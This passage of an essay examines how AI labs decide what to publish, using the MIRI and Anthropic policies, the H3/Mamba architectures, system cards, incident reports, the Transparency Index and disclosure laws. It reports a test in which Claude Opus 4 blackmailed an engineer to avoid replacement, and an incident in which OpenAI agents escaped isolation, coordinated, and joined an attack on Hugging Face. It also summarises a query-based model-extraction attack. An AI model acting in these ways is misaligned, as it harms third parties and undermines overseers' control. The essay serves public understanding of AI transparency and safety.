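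Szilard's idea of sharing papers among trusted laboratories would have had larger effects. If the group had included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI, GPT-1 might have appeared on schedule, but DeepSeek, EleutherAI and most universities would have had to wait for a leak or rediscover the design. The members could have kept a longer lead, which would have been useful if they had used it to work together on safety. But they would also have formed a club of rich competitors with good reasons to keep others out. Sharing might have made them less willing to pay for new research, since each would have owned less of what it discovered.

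A government could have been part of such an arrangement. Szilard persuaded the British to keep his patent on chain reactions secret in the 1930s, and since 1951 American law has allowed officials to keep secret any patent application whose disclosure might harm national security. In principle, they could have done this with Google's application for the transformer, but only if they had seen a translation system as a security risk. Even Google's own managers apparently did not see it as the basis of an important product.

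A rule could have blocked publication of the transformer only by restricting methods because they were general and efficient, whether or not anyone could describe a danger. But the same rule might also have stopped Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio from publishing their attention method in 2014, and Google's team would then have had much less to build on.

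## What labs that keep their methods secret still disclose

A lab that keeps its training methods secret can still publish safety research, test results and accounts of what went wrong. Most leading labs now do some of this, hoping to keep some benefits of openness without helping anyone build more powerful AI. This works only if a lab can tell which research is safe to share and is willing to share it.

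### Two publication policies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, studies how to keep very capable AI under control. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

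Soares thought it was very hard to predict what a new idea about AI would lead to, and illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the rounding error in a calculation could be. It makes computers more reliable but no faster, so a safety result of this kind would be harmless to share. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to discover the networks that can. Someone with a new result may not know for years which of the two it resembles.

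He also believed that secrecy helped people think, because researchers who expected to publish avoided ideas that might make AI more capable, including many that might also make it safer. MIRI's staff reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and raise money. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that the secret research had largely failed. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed MIRI's later turn towards policy and outreach. Other researchers can't learn much from the failed research because they don't know what MIRI tried.

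Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into three types. "Capabilities" research makes AI better at tasks in general, "alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work and studies what happens inside models. Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

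The first two types are hard to distinguish. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models more polite and also made ChatGPT a product people wanted. Anthropic acknowledged the debate over whether this was safety research, and said that it was. Anthropic's method of having a model criticise its answers according to written principles was also useful to competitors. DeepSeek used a version of it two years later to train V3.

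### From induction heads to new designs

Research on the inner workings of models, called interpretability, looks much safer to publish. Anthropic's researchers studied small transformers in which two attention heads together complete "Harry" with "Potter", and they named the second an "induction head". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that such heads play a major role whenever a large model learns from examples in its input, as GPT-3 did. An induction head can continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text, even if the pattern never occurred in the training data.

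That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this finding to improve a competitor of the transformer called the state space model. Like a recurrent network, it has a memory of fixed size, x, which it updates with each new input u to produce an output y:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

A, B, C and D are learned weights. Because they are the same for every token and the update uses only multiplication and addition, a GPU can process a whole text in parallel during training. The computation required also grows much more slowly with the length of the text than it does for attention. But these models predicted text worse than transformers, and researchers wanted to know why.

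Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks related to induction heads. In the first, a special marker appeared twice in a string of 30 tokens, and the model had to repeat after the second marker whatever had followed the first. In the second, the model had to remember several pairs of tokens and supply the missing half of one. They also trained larger models on OpenWebText, the students' copy of GPT-2's dataset, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

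| Model | Marker task (% correct) | Pairs task (% correct) | Perplexity on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

"Hungry Hungry Hippos" concluded that older state space models could not remember a token that followed a particular event or compare tokens in different places. It introduced H3, which was designed to do both. One of H3's memories holds the last few tokens, and another can hold a token for the rest of the text. The model compares tokens by multiplying the memories' outputs by other signals from the text. A version that kept two layers of attention reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the transformer's.

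A year later, Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, again used induction heads to motivate a new design. They let the model decide, token by token, how much of its memory to replace. In the simplest case, the update is:

new memory = e^(−Δ) × old memory + (1 − e^(−Δ)) × input

The model replaces 1% of its old memory when Δ is 0.01 and 95% when Δ is 3. Earlier state space models used the same Δ for every token. Mamba calculates it from the token itself, so it can store a name and ignore the filler words after it. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size, and that Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. They published the code and the weights.

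So safety research from Anthropic helped other people design more efficient language models. In the forum discussion *Interpretability externalities case study*, one participant argued that this would keep happening, because making AI more capable is easier than making it safe and more people work on capability. Another replied that no improvement of this kind had reached the best models or kept working as models grew. A third thought that building a thriving academic field mattered more than the occasional side effect.

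The discussion predates Mamba, and the second argument is weaker now. AI21 Labs and IBM have sold language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Google uses anything similar, because the companies don't describe their designs.

Still, these researchers took a test and some inspiration from induction heads, but not a design. The pairs task came from older work, and the researchers might well have found the same weakness without Anthropic. The case supports Soares's claim that the effects of a safety result are hard to predict, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have kept the work secret. Many safety researchers have also built on it, and the harm so far seems small.

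### When safety research embarrasses a company

Commercial interests can also stop a lab from publishing safety research. According to Sherwood News, the former DeepMind researchers who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 said the company had held back work on weaknesses in its own models and OpenAI's. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like hostile retaliation. Someone close to DeepMind replied that the lab did not block papers on security flaws, and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

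DeepMind has published some of its research. In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at DeepMind, and his colleagues there and elsewhere showed how to extract part of a private model by sending it ordinary queries. They spent less than $20 to work out the length of the token vectors in two of OpenAI's smaller models. OpenAI changed its service to make the attack harder.

A year later Carlini left for Anthropic. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientists should write papers without hype from press officers or hedging from lawyers. He said that DeepMind's leaders disagreed and that getting a paper approved had become considerably harder. He chose not to describe the specific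 disputes, so outsiders can't judge whether the company had good reasons.

Carlini was joining Anthropic, which keeps its training methods secret, but he didn't object to that. As he understood the company's view, safety shouldn't give any company a competitive advantage, because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe and everyone needs to. He admitted that he had received assurances that other employees might not get, and said that he did not trust Anthropic completely.

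His complaint matters more to the public than the loss of a paper on faster training. Competitors fall behind when a company hides a better method, but if it hides a flaw in a product that millions of people use, those people can't protect themselves, and other companies may have the same flaw.

### System cards, incident reports and proofs

The system card is the main document that labs now publish with a new model. It describes how the lab tested the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. OpenAI published one with GPT-4.

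Labs sometimes report troubling behavior by their own models in system cards. In May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and read emails revealing that another AI would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing Claude's values, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The card did not include the model's size or enough detail about its training for anyone to reproduce it.

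Labs have usually decided for themselves what goes into a model card and when to publish it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

Incident reports cover failures that tests did not prevent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, each published a technical report in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Other labs can use such details to check their own safeguards. But a lab can hide a failure much more easily if it harms nobody outside the lab. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about this one, because Hugging Face had made the breach public before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible.

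In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, but kept its method secret (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can verify and use those results without knowing anything about the model. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. AI researchers learned that a model could do this, but not how to build one. That knowledge may still encourage competitors, as GPT-3 and o1 did.

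### What the Transparency Index measures

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 questions, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover the data, computing power and methods behind a company's main model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, compiled the information themselves for six that did not, and discussed the scores with the companies.

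The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. These are the six companies with scores for all three years:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
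| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

The 17-point fall in the average exaggerates how much companies changed. The 2025 edition added four companies that averaged about 22, and some high scorers from 2024 were missing. The nine companies in both editions fell by about six points on average, from 55 to 49, despite large gains by IBM and the software company Writer. The researchers also made several questions harder, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

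Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

A company can score well for transparency without sharing a useful method. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Anthropic got 46 points and DeepSeek 32, although DeepSeek had published the weights and training method of the model assessed, R1, and Anthropic had published neither for Claude 4. Many of the questions concern other matters, such as usage policies, risk tests and whistleblower protection, and Anthropic earned its points there. The transformer paper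 would have scored well on design, data and computing power, and got almost nothing for the rest. Wan and colleagues designed the assessment to measure whether the public can hold a company to account, which has little to do with whether a competitor can copy its work.

### What the law requires

The researchers doubted that market forces would make companies more open about many of these subjects. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied to the largest developers since January 2026.

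| Who receives the information | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training data | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Regulators | On request, the model's design, size, training methods and computation; for the most powerful models, serious incidents | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
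| Companies that build on the model | What it can and can't do, and how to use it | No separate duty |

Both laws protect trade secrets. European officials must keep what they receive confidential, and California's law lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, though they must explain in general terms what they removed and why. Neither law requires a lab to tell the public how it trained a model. European regulators can therefore learn things about GPT-6 or Claude that are unavailable to outside scientists, but they can't share them for others to test.

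The laws also cover models rather than discoveries. SB 53 applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about four million times as many as the larger 2017 transformer took. A lab that found a method as important as the transformer today and tried it only on small models would not have to tell anyone. By the time the method appeared in a product, regulators might see it named in a confidential file.

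### Can outsiders build on it, or check it?

A researcher in Alec Radford's position in 2017, with a promising idea and little computing power, would find almost nothing to build with in system cards, incident reports or legal filings. Papers by DeepSeek and universities would be much more useful. But someone checking whether a model is safe to use would learn far more from a system card than anyone could have learned about risks from the transformer paper.

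But she would have to take most of the card on trust. A Harvard group could rebuild the transformer and check Google's result. Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often lack the test questions and code needed to repeat a lab's evaluation of a secret model. The company can also change the model or cut off their access at any time, and they can't retrain it to find out what caused a dangerous behaviour. Secretive labs come closest to the openness of 2017 when they publish something that people can check without the lab's help, such as a proof in Lean or a security flaw that anyone can reproduce.
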